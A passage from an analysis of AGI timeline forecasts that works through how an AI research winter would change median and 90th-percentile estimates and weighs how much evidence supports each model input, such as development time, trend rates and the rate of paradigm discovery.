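A winter could also speed up discovery if researchers turned to neglected ideas, as some did in the 1990s. If the severe winter cuts the rate for present methods by 80% but doubles the discovery rate to 10% for the same 13 years, the median rises from 8.6 to 12.7 years, while the 90th percentile falls from 33.5 to 29. Such a winter would delay AGI if present methods work and bring it forward if they don't.

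### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The estimate of development time has the best historical support. Five years matches how long the transformer took to develop, but it could be far too short for a method that needs new chips or data from the physical world.

Measured trends are also evidence about the rate at which present methods might produce AGI, but forecasters interpret them very differently. At a rate of 15% a year, the chance of AGI before 2028 is about 15%. Lifland and colleagues give a similar milestone a 35% to 65% chance, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. Their evidence is mostly about coding and AI research, so extending it to all cognitive work requires judgement.

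The 60% chance that present methods are enough is almost entirely a judgement, because there is no record of comparable cases from which to calculate it. Most researchers in the AAAI survey of early 2025 would have chosen a much lower figure, but the results of 2026 are a good reason to choose a higher one than theirs.

The discovery rate is the weakest input because it depends on what counts as a paradigm. Counting advances the size of the transformer, at one every nine years, gives a rate of 11% a year. Counting only changes as large as the move from hand-written rules to learned weights, at one in 70 years, gives 1.4% a year. With everything else in the example unchanged, the 90th percentile is about 20 years at the higher rate and about 102 years at the lower one.
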